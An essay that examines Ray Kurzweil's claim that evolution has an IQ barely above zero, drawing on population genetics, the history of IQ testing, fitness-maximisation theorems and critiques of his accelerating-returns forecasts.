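# Evolution as an Optimising Process with an IQ, and What the Comparison Implies for Machine Intelligence

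## Natural selection, fitness and what an IQ measures

Biologists credit natural selection with the close fit between living things and their surroundings, from the focusing of an eye to the planning that a brain can do. It works without a designer, but people have long compared its products with designed ones, and some have compared the process itself with a mind. In books published in 1990 and 1999, Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer on the future of technology, argued that evolution is an intelligent process, but one so slow that its IQ is only just above zero. On this view, people are more intelligent than the process that made them, and may in turn make machines more intelligent than themselves. The argument uses terms from population biology and mental testing, where they have fairly exact meanings.

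### How natural selection works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes one of Darwin's examples, in which some wolves have longer legs than others. The longer-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more pups, which tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, a trait that began in a few animals spreads through the population without any wolf intending it or any breeder arranging it.

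In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced such stories to three conditions. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that differ. If all the wolves' legs are the same length, selection has no differences to act on. If leg length doesn't affect the number of pups, long legs can become more common only by luck. And if some wolves have long legs merely because they ate well when young, their pups won't inherit them. (The conditions do not cover every case. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a variant with no more offspring than its rival will still spread if it breeds twice as fast.) Natural selection, then, is the change in a population that follows when heritable variants differ in how many offspring they leave.

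A little arithmetic gives a feel for the pace. Suppose that one gene affects leg length and comes in two versions, or alleles: *A*, which lengthens the legs, and *a*, which does not. Each wolf carries two copies, one from each parent. Let *p* be the share of *A* among all the copies in the population and *q* the share of *a*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the standard formula for the share of *A* in the next generation:

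$$p' = \frac{p\,(p\,w_D + q\,w_H)}{p^2\,w_D + 2pq\,w_H + q^2\,w_R}$$

Here $w_D$, $w_H$ and $w_R$ are the fitnesses of wolves with two, one and no copies of *A*. If these have invented values of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and *A* starts at 10 per cent, the numerator is 0.111 and the denominator is 1.02, so the new share is 10.9 per cent. An observer in the field would miss a rise of less than one percentage point, but the same rule, applied repeatedly, takes *A* past 90 per cent in about fifty generations.

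The denominator of the formula is the population's mean fitness, which is fitness averaged over all its members. In this example it rises from 1.02 to 1.18 as *A* spreads. It rises because the three fitness values stay fixed. Whether mean fitness rises in general is harder to say.

A variant's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring, usually relative to its rivals and always in a particular environment. If fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing, as opponents of Darwin's theory have complained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the usual reply among philosophers, that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and a wolf with excellent legs can be fit and still die under a rockfall before it breeds.

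Even this is a simplification. An organism that leaves two offspring every year and one that alternates between one and three both average two. After two years, though, the steady line has four descendants and the erratic line has three, so variability alone can put a variant at a disadvantage. Biologists have found other such complications, and perhaps no single formula covers them all. The expected number of offspring is good enough for most purposes, but anyone who says that evolution maximises fitness should say which quantity they mean.

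### Climbing a landscape

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed the fitness landscape, a picture that biologists still use. It is a map of every possible genotype (the full set of gene variants an organism might carry), with genotypes that differ by a single change placed next to each other. The height of each point is that genotype's fitness. A population is a cluster of points on the map, and selection tends to move the cluster uphill.

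The fitness landscape is an appealing picture but hard to take literally. A real one has about as many dimensions as the organism has genes, and its heights change over time. When prey get faster, for example, legs that were once fast enough for a predator become too slow.

Going uphill is also a well-known method in computing, where it is a simple form of search, which means working through candidate solutions to find a good one. Someone planning a delivery round through forty towns can start with any order, swap two stops, and keep the swap if it makes the round shorter. They repeat this until no swap shortens the round. This method is called hill-climbing, and it will usually turn a terrible route into a decent one. It needs only a way to make small changes and a way to compare each new route with the previous one. It needs no insight into geography and no foresight, in the sense of choosing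 a step for its predicted later results.

Hill-climbing is an example of an optimising process: a process that reliably moves a system towards states that rank high on some measure. "High" does not mean "highest", and a toy case shows the gap. Take a landscape of eight genotypes, each with three genes that can be off (0) or on (1), and with invented heights:

| Genotype | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
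|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

A climber starts at 000 and changes one gene at a time, always taking the best available improvement. Only one of the three neighbours, 100, is fitter, so the climber moves there. The neighbours of 100 are 000, 110 and 101, and all three are less fit, so the climb ends at a fitness of 1.10. The best genotype, 111, has a fitness of 1.50 and is only two changes away, but both routes to it begin with a step down, which the rule forbids. The genotype 100 is a local peak, meaning that it is fitter than all its neighbours but not the fittest genotype overall.

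Suppose the climber starts at 010 instead, which is worse than 000. It moves to the best neighbour, 011, and from there to the best neighbour of 011, which is 111, the top. So where hill-climbing ends depends on where it starts, and a good result so far does not guarantee a good result later.

Natural selection resembles this procedure but is not identical to it. A population occupies many points at once, mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and chance has a large effect, especially in small populations. Wright saw this effect of chance as a way out of local peaks. A small, partly isolated group can drift downhill by accident, reach the foot of a higher peak, climb it, and then spread its genes to the rest of the population. A changing environment can also turn a peak into a slope. Real populations therefore get stuck on local peaks less easily than the climber in the table does.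 Local peaks still matter, because selection alone cannot take a population through a loss in fitness to reach a later gain.

### What an IQ is

Mental testing began in French schools in the first years of the twentieth century, when Alfred Binet devised questions to find out why certain children were failing. The children had to repeat strings of digits, define words such as "house", and explain what a fly, an ant and a butterfly have in common. A child's mental age was the age at which the average child did as well. Binet compared mental age with real age by subtraction, which is a weak measure because being two years ahead means much more at six than at twelve.

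The German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age instead, so that a child developing normally scored 1 at any age (Kovacs and Pléh, 2023, *William Stern*). American psychologists multiplied the result by 100. A six-year-old who does as well as the average eight-year-old therefore has an IQ of 133 (Elsbeth Stern, 2017, *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*). A twelve-year-old who does as well as the average fourteen-year-old has an IQ of 117.

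The quotient breaks down for adults. Average scores stop rising somewhere after adolescence, while birthdays keep coming. If scores levelled off at sixteen, a perfectly average person of thirty-two would have an IQ of 50. Psychologists in the United States, led by Robert Yerkes, therefore compared each person with others of the same age, and modern tests still do. The average score for the age group becomes 100, and the distance from that average, in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), sets the rest:

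$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{person's score} - \text{average score}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The formula no longer divides by age, so the word "quotient" is a leftover. The score now measures only a person's standing relative to other people. The standard deviation of 15 is also a choice, and *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* mentions scales that use 16 or 24. A performance three standard deviations above average scores 145 on the common scale, but would score 148 or 172 on those.

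### Why evolution cannot have one

Stern's original quotient has time in the denominator, as Kurzweil's measure does, but it does not support his comparison. If evolution is generously given the mental age of a bright adult, say twenty, then dividing by the roughly four billion years that life has existed and multiplying by 100 gives 0.0000005, which is just above zero. But a child's age is in the quotient to pick out the right children for comparison, and has nothing to do with how long the child took over the test. "Mental age" means the average score of people of a given age on a given set of questions. Nobody has put such questions to natural selection, and it is not clear what doing so would involve. There is also no age group of other four-billion-year-old processes from which to take a norm.

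The modern score works no better, because it only compares a person with other test-takers. It also gives zero a different meaning from the one Kurzweil's phrase suggests. On the usual scale, an IQ of 0 is 6.7 standard deviations below average. If the bell curve held that far out, about one person in 76 billion would have a negative IQ. On the scale with a standard deviation of 24, zero is only 4.2 standard deviations below average. Because the position of zero depends on the choice of scale, an IQ of 0 does not mean an absence of intelligence, just as zero degrees Celsius does not mean an absence of heat.

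Real IQ tests stop distinguishing between people long before that point. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* found that, among people with IQs in the 40s, 82.6 per cent of subtest scores were at the lowest value the scale allows.

 People who differ visibly in vocabulary and everyday skills can therefore get the same bottom mark.

William Stern's *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (1925) denied that any absolute measure of mental development exists, so nobody can say whether a child's mind advances more between six and seven than between ten and eleven. Stern also held that the IQ captures only how well someone handles tasks set by others, and he doubted that high scorers were always the most creative people. This poses a problem for Kurzweil's usage, because the case for calling evolution intelligent rests on what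 it has produced. Heinemann (2023), in *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts*, quotes the definition of intelligence from Stern's 1912 book, which required an individual who consciously adapts his thinking to new demands.

Read charitably, "IQ" in Kurzweil's claim is a loose name for a rate of achievement, meaning what a process accomplishes, discounted by how long it takes. "Time-penalised intelligence" would be a clumsier but more accurate name. This reading frees the claim from age groups and test norms, but it still assumes that evolution, people and machines can all be placed on one line from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this assumption the linear model of intelligence. Any claim that intelligence grows exponentially also depends on it, because such a claim needs a single quantity to plot against time.

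Without the test score, the argument depends on three questions. Does evolution optimise anything, as the hill-climber in the table does, or does it only appear to when the fitness values stay fixed? If it does optimise, is that enough to make it intelligent, given that hill-climbing gets good results with no foresight? What would either answer tell us about machines, which people design and train by other means and on a far shorter timescale?

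## Kurzweil's argument that evolution's IQ is just above zero

In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, a letter entitled "Darwin among the Machines". He compared the rapid improvement of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants, and concluded that people were making their own successors, which would one day keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. Butler was at least half joking, since he also recommended destroying every machine immediately, and he did not try to measure intelligence. Kurzweil's argument centres on the same contrast in speed, but he treats speed as part of intelligence.

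### The versions of 1990 and 1999

In a three-page section of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* headed "Evolution as an Intelligent Process", Kurzweil (1990) argued that we may call evolution intelligent because it creates designs. But intelligence tests have time limits, so he weighed evolution's achievements against its very slow pace and put its intelligence quotient at "only infinitesimally greater than zero". He thought that this was still enough, given time, to beat entropy, the general tendency of things to fall into disorder.

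Nine years later Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, repeated the verdict almost word for word and built a longer case around it. Evolution is now a "master programmer" whose programs are written in DNA, and also a sloppy and inefficient one. It has left billions of bits of code with no comments and no user manual. By the estimates of the time, 97 per cent of the human genome produced no protein and appeared useless, which left about 23 megabytes of working code, less than Microsoft Word. One apparently meaningless sequence of 300 letters turned up 300,000 times. (Geneticists have since found that some of the supposedly idle DNA switches genes on and off, so 97 per cent is too high a figure for waste.)

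Kurzweil also criticises evolution's method. Its changes are random, and most are harmful. It selects only on whether the whole organism survives and reproduces, and he doubted, as he had in 1990, that this could improve more than a few traits at a time. Like a hill-climbing algorithm stuck on a local peak, evolution cannot easily start a design again from scratch, which is why mammals still think with slow neurons.

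Kurzweil defines zero as "truly arbitrary behavior". This gives his scale an absolute zero, which a real IQ scale lacks, and makes the claim easier to understand. Evolution does slightly better than chance, and the advantage adds up over billions of years. He compares this advantage to the tiny excess of matter over antimatter in the early universe, which left a universe made almost entirely of matter.

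Kurzweil's forecast changed far more between 1990 and 1999 than his argument about evolution's IQ, which had become no stronger. In 1990 he thought that machines might need another few thousand years to match or surpass people. By 1999 he expected them to do it within the lifetimes of most of his readers, with a $1,000 computer matching the computing capacity of one human brain by 2019 and of about a thousand brains by 2029. The new dates came from the law of accelerating returns, a claim about exponential progress that he introduced in his 1999 book.

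In the opening pages of his most recent book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil bases his case on the law of accelerating returns, citing the falling price of computing, and does not mention evolution's IQ. He keeps 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his name for the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence beyond what we can now imagine.

### The argument step by step

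Kurzweil writes for a general audience and never numbers his premises. Set out in order, the 1999 argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Evolution has produced designs of great complexity, including the human brain.
2. A process that produces such designs is intelligent to some degree.
3. So evolution is intelligent to some degree.
4. The longer a process takes over its designs, the less intelligent it is.
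5. Evolution took billions of years.
6. So evolution's intelligence is barely above zero.
7. People will equal evolution's achievement within thousands of years, because they will build machines at least as intelligent as themselves.
8. So people are far more intelligent than evolution.
9. Evolution created people, so a creation can be more intelligent than its creator.
10. Technology, and computing above all, improves exponentially.
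11. So machines will become more intelligent than people, and soon.

After line 9, the argument moves from claiming that a creation can be more intelligent than its creator to predicting that this will happen again. If people really are more intelligent than the process that created them, then such a thing is possible. But one example does very little to make a second likely, since people have also created many things that are less intelligent than they are. The prediction therefore rests entirely on the exponential improvement in line 10, which has nothing to do with how intelligent evolution is, so someone could reject everything in the first nine lines and still accept the forecast.

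Kurzweil's argument in the 1999 text is also circular. He says that people have beaten evolution, on the grounds that their machines will ultimately match and exceed human intelligence. He then presents this as a precedent for machines beating people. The precedent already assumes that machines will get that far, so a reader who doubts they will has no reason to accept the precedent.

The argument can easily avoid circularity by basing the comparison on things people have already made, such as aeroplanes and vaccines. But comparing the achievement of a jumbo jet with that of an albatross then requires a unit of achievement.

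### Dividing achievement by time

Kurzweil speaks of factoring evolution's achievements by its pace. He gives no formula, but the simplest one that fits his words is

$$I = \frac{A}{T}$$

where *I* is time-penalised intelligence, *A* is what the process has achieved and *T* is how long it took. For *T* he offers billions of years in the case of life and tens of thousands in the case of human technology. With four billion and 40,000, evolution took 100,000 times as long. People therefore come out ahead only if their technology is worth more than a hundred-thousandth of everything that evolution has produced, human brains included. Perhaps it is. But someone who thinks a living cell a greater feat than the entire contents of the patent office can reverse the ranking, and nothing in either book shows that they are wrong.

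The result also depends on how the penalty grows with time. Dividing by time is about as harsh as a simple rule gets. If the penalty grew with the logarithm of time instead, evolution's would be only about twice as large as people's and would not bring its score near zero. Timed IQ tests don't show which rule is right, because they mostly don't divide by time. A correct answer within the limit earns its points, sometimes with a bonus for speed, and a late one earns nothing.

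Kurzweil comes closest to a measure of *A* in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a short restatement of the law. He defines "order" as information that fits a purpose, and the amount of order as how well it fits. He distinguishes this from the quantity of information. Doubling the size of a file of radiation readings adds data without adding order, and a new scientific theory may bring more order by being simpler than the old ones. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't give a number and is difficult to use for ranking.

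For living things, Kurzweil says, the purpose is survival. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years and our own species for a few hundred thousand, so by this test it is hard to see why the human genome should contain more order than a bacterial one. Purposes also differ from one process to another. His own example of an artificial case is a program that evolves strategies for the stock market, where the purpose is to make money. A good fit to survival and a good fit to making money have no common scale, any more than a well-fitting shoe and a well-fitting key do. Comparing evolution with human engineers requires exactly such a scale. (Population geneticists do have a candidate unit for what selection achieves, bits of information per generation, but Kurzweil does not use it.)

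Even if somebody solved this problem, they would still have to decide what to count as time. The wolves' long-legged allele took about fifty generations to spread. Suppose an allele spread equally far through a population of microbes, also in fifty generations. Suppose too that there are 10,000 wolves with four years to a generation, and a billion microbes with twenty minutes to a generation.

| Population | Time | Generations | Individuals tried |
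|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 wolves | 200 years | 50 | 500,000 |
| 1 billion microbes | 17 hours | 50 | 50 billion |

The achievement is the same in both rows. Measured by calendar time, selection in the microbes is about 100,000 times as intelligent as selection in the wolves. Measured by generations, the two are equal. If each new individual counts as one trial of a design, selection in the wolves is 100,000 times as intelligent, because it got the same result from that many fewer trials. Each of these measures is reasonable for some purpose, and none is the single correct measure of evolution's speed. Calendar time matters to a hospital facing a resistant infection, and the number of trials matters to an engineer who has to pay for each prototype.

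Kurzweil partly concedes this. In a dialogue at the end of the 1999 chapter, an imaginary reader objects that viruses and bacteria seem to be using evolution to outsmart us. He replies that evolution works on different timescales and that "If we speed it up, it can be smarter than us." Evolutionary algorithms, computer programs that search for a solution by varying and selecting candidates, work in his view because they run a million or a billion times faster than nature does. But if the same procedure is nearly mindless in a herd of elephants and smarter than people in a fast computer, the score largely measures how quickly one generation replaces another. Evolution would then have a different IQ for each organism and each machine, rather than an IQ of its own.

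Whether slowness shows a lack of intelligence is open to question, but Kurzweil's examples are well chosen to support his view that it does. A person with a big cat overhead needs a plan in a second or two, and an employer will not wait a hundred years for a marketing campaign. In both cases, a late answer counts as a failure. Natural populations face deadlines too. When the climate changes faster than selection can alter a species, the species dies out, and most species that ever lived are now extinct.

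The examples work less well for problems without a deadline. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, which had defeated mathematicians for three and a half centuries. Nobody thinks less of him for taking so long, because nobody else had solved it. A consistent time penalty would favour him, since the solving time for everyone else was still increasing. Evolution is in the same position on many problems. People cannot yet build a mosquito, or even a bacterium, from raw chemicals. For every design that evolution has produced and people have not, *T* is finite for evolution and unknown for people. Kurzweil's verdict holds at most for the designs that both have produced, such as flying machines and pumps, and for these it means only that people took less time.

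Kurzweil is still right that people produce new designs enormously faster, in calendar time, than natural selection does in large animals, and that matters for forecasting technology. But this only compares rates for particular tasks, and his argument needs an overall ranking of minds.

### The law of accelerating returns

The dates come from elsewhere. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the law as a series of claims about any "evolutionary process", a term that for him covers both the evolution of life and the development of technology. Each stage of such a process produces better methods, and the next stage uses these methods to make better ones still. DNA, for instance, gave life a way to record its results, and today's engineers design new computers on existing computers. If the rate of progress is proportional to the progress already made, then

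$$\frac{dP}{dt} = kP, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(t) = P(0)\,e^{kt}$$

where *P* is the level of progress and *k* is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth, in which *P* doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil adds a second loop. Success attracts money and talent, so *k* itself increases and the doublings come closer together. He finds this in the history of computing, where the speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

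Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows forever. Vacuum tubes shrank until engineers could make them no smaller, and by then transistors had a market of their own. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, and a succession of these curves makes up the overall exponential. Technology took over from biology in the same way. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, the earliest tools tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few. "Law" is too strong a word for this pattern. The New York Review of Books, reviewing the 1999 book, described the law as Kurzweil's invention.

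The 2001 essay also contains his best-known calculation. He says that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have credited each decade with the rate it reaches at its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000, though this hardly affects his point. By the same method, he expected a full century of progress in the first 25 years. That period has just ended, but nobody can say whether the prediction came true, because overall progress, like evolution's achievement, has no unit of measurement.

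Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, attacks the exponential itself. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that all natural growth turns out in the end to follow an S-curve, of which the simplest is the logistic:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *M* is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the midpoint and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. Well below the ceiling this curve is nearly identical to an exponential, so a forecaster with a century of exponential data can't tell which of the two it follows. When the growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent too high. Cumulative oil production in the United States closely followed an exponential from 1859 to 1951 and then fell below it. Modis also answers the argument about a relay of S-curves, saying that the relay will itself form a larger S-curve and level off.

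He is surely right that growth in a finite world meets limits. But we can't use his argument to predict when growth will level off unless we know the ceiling. Without it, an S-curve is about as unhelpful for forecasting as an exponential with an unknown end. His own estimates of the ceiling were too low. He thought that the number of transistors on a chip could increase at most eightfold before reaching a ceiling in the 2020s, but manufacturers have since gone from a few billion to more than a hundred billion. He also thought that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and it is now above 90.

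### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil has real measurements for computing, but for biology he relies on a list of important events and the gaps between them, which he plots on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". His source notes for the chart cite research on early relatives of the reptiles, birds and mammals, then on the first mammals, the ancestor of living primates, and the genera of the human lineage. The events get closer together towards the present, and Kurzweil interprets this as acceleration.

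*Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes the biologist PZ Myers, who points out that the cow's ancestry has similar milestones, running from the first cells, animals and mammals to the hoofed mammals, the cattle family and the cow. Cows share our milestones for the first few billion years of the chart, so Myers jokingly asks whether they were, or still are, on course for the Singularity. The milestones bunch up near the present whichever species the compiler starts from, because biologists classify living things in groups within groups. Anyone who traces a living species back through its groups will find fine, recent divisions near the present and broad, ancient ones further back.

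Kurzweil has a reply to the charge that he picked events to suit his line. He collected more than a dozen lists by other people, among them Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, most of whom had no interest in acceleration, and the combined points still fell close to a straight line. This does clear him of hand-picking. It is less effective against Myers, since every compiler was a human being writing for other human beings, and all of them could share a preference for the human line and for recent events. (His published answer to Myers in 2010, as Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* reported it, concerned a different dispute, about whether the genome reveals how the brain works.)

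Kurzweil cites Modis in support. Modis had condensed such lists into a set of "canonical milestones", and his graph closely resembled Kurzweil's. He notes that the dates are mostly averages over clusters of events, which leaves the compiler much freedom in choosing what each cluster includes. The two men disagree about what the milestones imply. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that an exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared, while his S-curve puts the next one around 2033. Looking back in 2024 over nearly the same years, Kurzweil counts smartphones, social media and large language models as signs that progress kept accelerating. Both knew about the same inventions, but they have no agreed rule for what makes an invention a milestone, so the record of the past two decades can't be used to decide between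 them.

Kevin Drum made the most damaging criticism of the chart in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), although he already believed that intelligent machines were coming. He noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should now be arriving about once a week.

Some arithmetic explains why. Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so that each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by ten. One axis shows how long ago an event happened, *T*, and the other shows the gap before the next event, *D*. In Drum's examples, the gap was several thousand years at a distance of 10,000 years, a few decades at a distance of a century, and a week at a distance of a month. In each case *D* is very roughly a quarter or a third of *T*. A straight line of this kind means

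$$D = cT$$

with *c* a fixed fraction, so the rate of events, 1/*D*, becomes infinite when *T* reaches zero. And *T* is zero on the day that somebody draws the chart. A scholar in 1900 whose list thinned out with distance in the same way would have drawn the same line and found history accelerating without limit towards 1900. The pattern is what one would expect if chroniclers simply remember recent centuries in more detail than remote ones. It is also the wrong pattern for the law, because exponential growth never becomes infinite at any date.

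Kurzweil's emailed reply, which Washington Monthly printed, concedes most of the criticism. He agrees that one shouldn't extrapolate from a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that a logarithmic time axis of this sort can't extend into the future anyway. He says the chart is meant only to show past acceleration. To make a forecast, he says, one should plot progress on a linear time axis and check that the trend will not run into a limit. He points to another of his charts, which does this for the speed at which people adopted the telephone, television and later inventions.

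This is a fair reply, but it removes biological evolution from the forecast. The milestones from the first cells to the first humans are on the chart that Kurzweil says nobody should extend, and he extends only trends in technology. His long-standing prediction that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 therefore doesn't depend on evolution's slowness.

The technological trend, at least, can be tested. In 2001 Kurzweil said that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year, and that the doubling time was shrinking. Even a steady yearly doubling from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied it about 260,000 times. In 2024 Kurzweil put the increase over that period at about 11,200 times after inflation, which works out to one doubling about every sixteen months. That is still extraordinarily fast growth, but slower than he said.

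## Whether natural selection optimises anything

Kurzweil calls evolution intelligent because of the designs it has produced, so his argument depends on selection working reliably towards something. Biologists disagree about whether it does, roughly according to what they study. Ecologists, who try to explain how animals behave, often assume that selection maximises fitness, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes three textbooks to that effect in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Most population geneticists, who calculate what happens to genes, doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. One of them, A. W. F. Edwards, called hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for the way real inheritance works. The ecologists may be relying on a false assumption, but the geneticists still have to explain why living things end up so well adapted.

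### Fisher's theorem

In the simplest populations, selection does just what the ecologists expect. Suppose that each organism carries one copy of a gene, as a bacterium does, and that a new variant leaves 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that its rival leaves. If the variant's share of the population is *p*, its share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{1.1\,p}{1.1\,p + 1.0\,(1-p)}$$

The denominator is again mean fitness. The ratio of the variant to its rival grows by 10 per cent every generation. For the variant to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, that ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1. This is a factor of 9,801, which takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1, or about 96 generations.

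| Generation | Variant's share | Mean fitness | Gain in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.001 | 0.0001 |
| 24 | 9% | 1.009 | 0.0008 |
| 48 | 50% | 1.050 | 0.0024 |
| 72 | 91% | 1.091 | 0.0008 |
| 96 | 99% | 1.099 | 0.0001 |

Mean fitness rises at every step and ends just short of its highest possible value, 1.1. It rises fastest halfway through, when the population is most mixed. The gain in the last column always equals the variance in fitness (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the mean.

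The English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher turned this pattern into what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. He stated that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, and he compared the result with the second law of thermodynamics. Selection doesn't always raise mean fitness, but many readers thought Fisher had proved that it does, because a variance can't be negative. Fisher knew that it doesn't, and he later constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. In 1972 George Price, an American chemist turned geneticist, found an interpretation under which the theorem is exactly true.

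Price's reading depends on the average effect of an allele. Roughly, this is how much an individual's fitness would change, on average, if it had one more copy of that allele. More exactly, Fisher looked for the numbers $\beta_i$ that best predict the fitness of each genotype by simple addition, so that $W_{ij}$ is as close as possible to $\beta_i + \beta_j$ (he minimised the sum of the squared errors). If $P_i$ is the frequency of allele *i*, and each individual carries two copies of the gene, mean fitness is

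$$\bar{W} = 2\sum_i P_i\,\beta_i$$

From one generation to the next, both the frequencies and the average effects may change. The theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from the new frequencies, with the average effects held at their old values:

$$\Delta_F \bar{W} = 2\sum_i (P_i' - P_i)\,\beta_i = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{W}}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation in fitness that the sums of average effects account for. Fisher worked in continuous time, where the division by mean fitness drops out. In the bacterial example the average effects never change, so this partial change is the whole change, but elsewhere it may not be. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes the split between the two kinds of change in Fisher's terms, with natural selection causing the changes in frequency and a changing context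 causing the changes in average effects.

Fisher himself added the missing part ten pages after the theorem. He wrote the total rate of change in mean fitness, *M*, as

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = W - D - \frac{M}{C}$$

where *W* is the additive genetic variance, *D* is the rate at which a deteriorating environment lowers fitness, and the last term allows for crowding. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revived this neglected equation and built a more realistic version, in which the best value of a trait shifts steadily as the environment changes. The population follows the best value but never catches up. It settles at a fixed distance behind, which is larger if the environment changes faster and smaller if mutation supplies more variation. Selection then adds to mean fitness all the time, the moving environment takes it away again, and the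 total stays where it is. Wolves chasing ever-faster deer could spend a million years like this.

### Organisms that act as if they were maximising

Ecologists mostly want to know why an individual animal behaves as it does, and they use optimality models to find out. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith explained the method in a 1990 review, *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology*. The modeller lists the options open to the animal, picks a measure of success that should correlate with fitness, works out which option scores highest, and compares it with what real animals do.

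In a hypothetical bird species, chicks compete for food, so each chick in a clutch of *n* eggs survives with probability 1 − 0.1*n*. The expected number of survivors is *n*(1 − 0.1*n*), which is 2.4 for four eggs, 2.5 for five and 2.4 for six, so the model predicts clutches of five. If the birds lay four, the modeller suspects that the model omits something, perhaps that raising a big brood exhausts the mother and leaves her with fewer chicks next year. Parker and Maynard Smith offered such models as a way to test biologists' understanding of an animal's constraints, not as proof that selection finds the best solution.

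No bird needs to do the sum. If clutch size is heritable, birds that lay five will leave more descendants, and in time most birds will lay five. Alan Grafen, a zoologist at Oxford, has tried since the late 1990s to turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem. His starting point is an equation of Price's:

$$\Delta\bar{p} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, p)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring and *p* is any heritable score, such as how many copies of an allele the individual carries. The average score rises if individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring. Grafen then borrowed the optimisation programme from economics, which is a set of options and a quantity to maximise. He proved four links between optimisation programmes and this change in the average score.

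The links apply to the birds as follows. If every bird lays the best clutch, selection changes nothing, and no other available clutch size would spread if it appeared. If every bird lays four eggs, selection again changes nothing, but a five-egg variant would spread. If some lay four and others five, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with success. If selection is changing nothing and no available alternative would spread, every bird is already laying the best clutch.

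Grafen's proof assumes that there is no mutation, that genes pass fairly from parents to offspring, that all individuals face the same options in the same surroundings, and that no individual's fitness depends on what others do. He later extended it to social behaviour by replacing an individual's own fitness with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Grafen defends the ecologist's habit of treating an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness. He does not claim that selection always moves a population towards higher fitness. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen (2014) insists that fitness maximisation, as biologists use the idea, is not a Lyapunov or gradient function, meaning a quantity that moves in only one direction as a system changes.

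### How selection can make a population less fit

The assumption that nobody's fitness depends on what others do is often false. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how much can go wrong without it. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose now that payoffs are numbers of offspring, that offspring behave like their parents, and that everyone meets one partner at random. With a share *x* of cooperators in the population, the fitnesses are

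$$w_C = 3x, \qquad w_D = 5x + 1(1-x) = 1 + 4x, \qquad \bar{w} = 1 + 3x - x^2$$

Defectors always do better than cooperators, by 1 + *x*, so selection increases their share in every generation. Mean fitness falls as a result, because it is higher when there are more cooperators.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
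| 13 | 0.2% | 1.01 |

A population that had been tripling every generation ends up barely replacing itself. If mutual defection produced 0.9 offspring per individual instead of 1, the same process would drive the population extinct.

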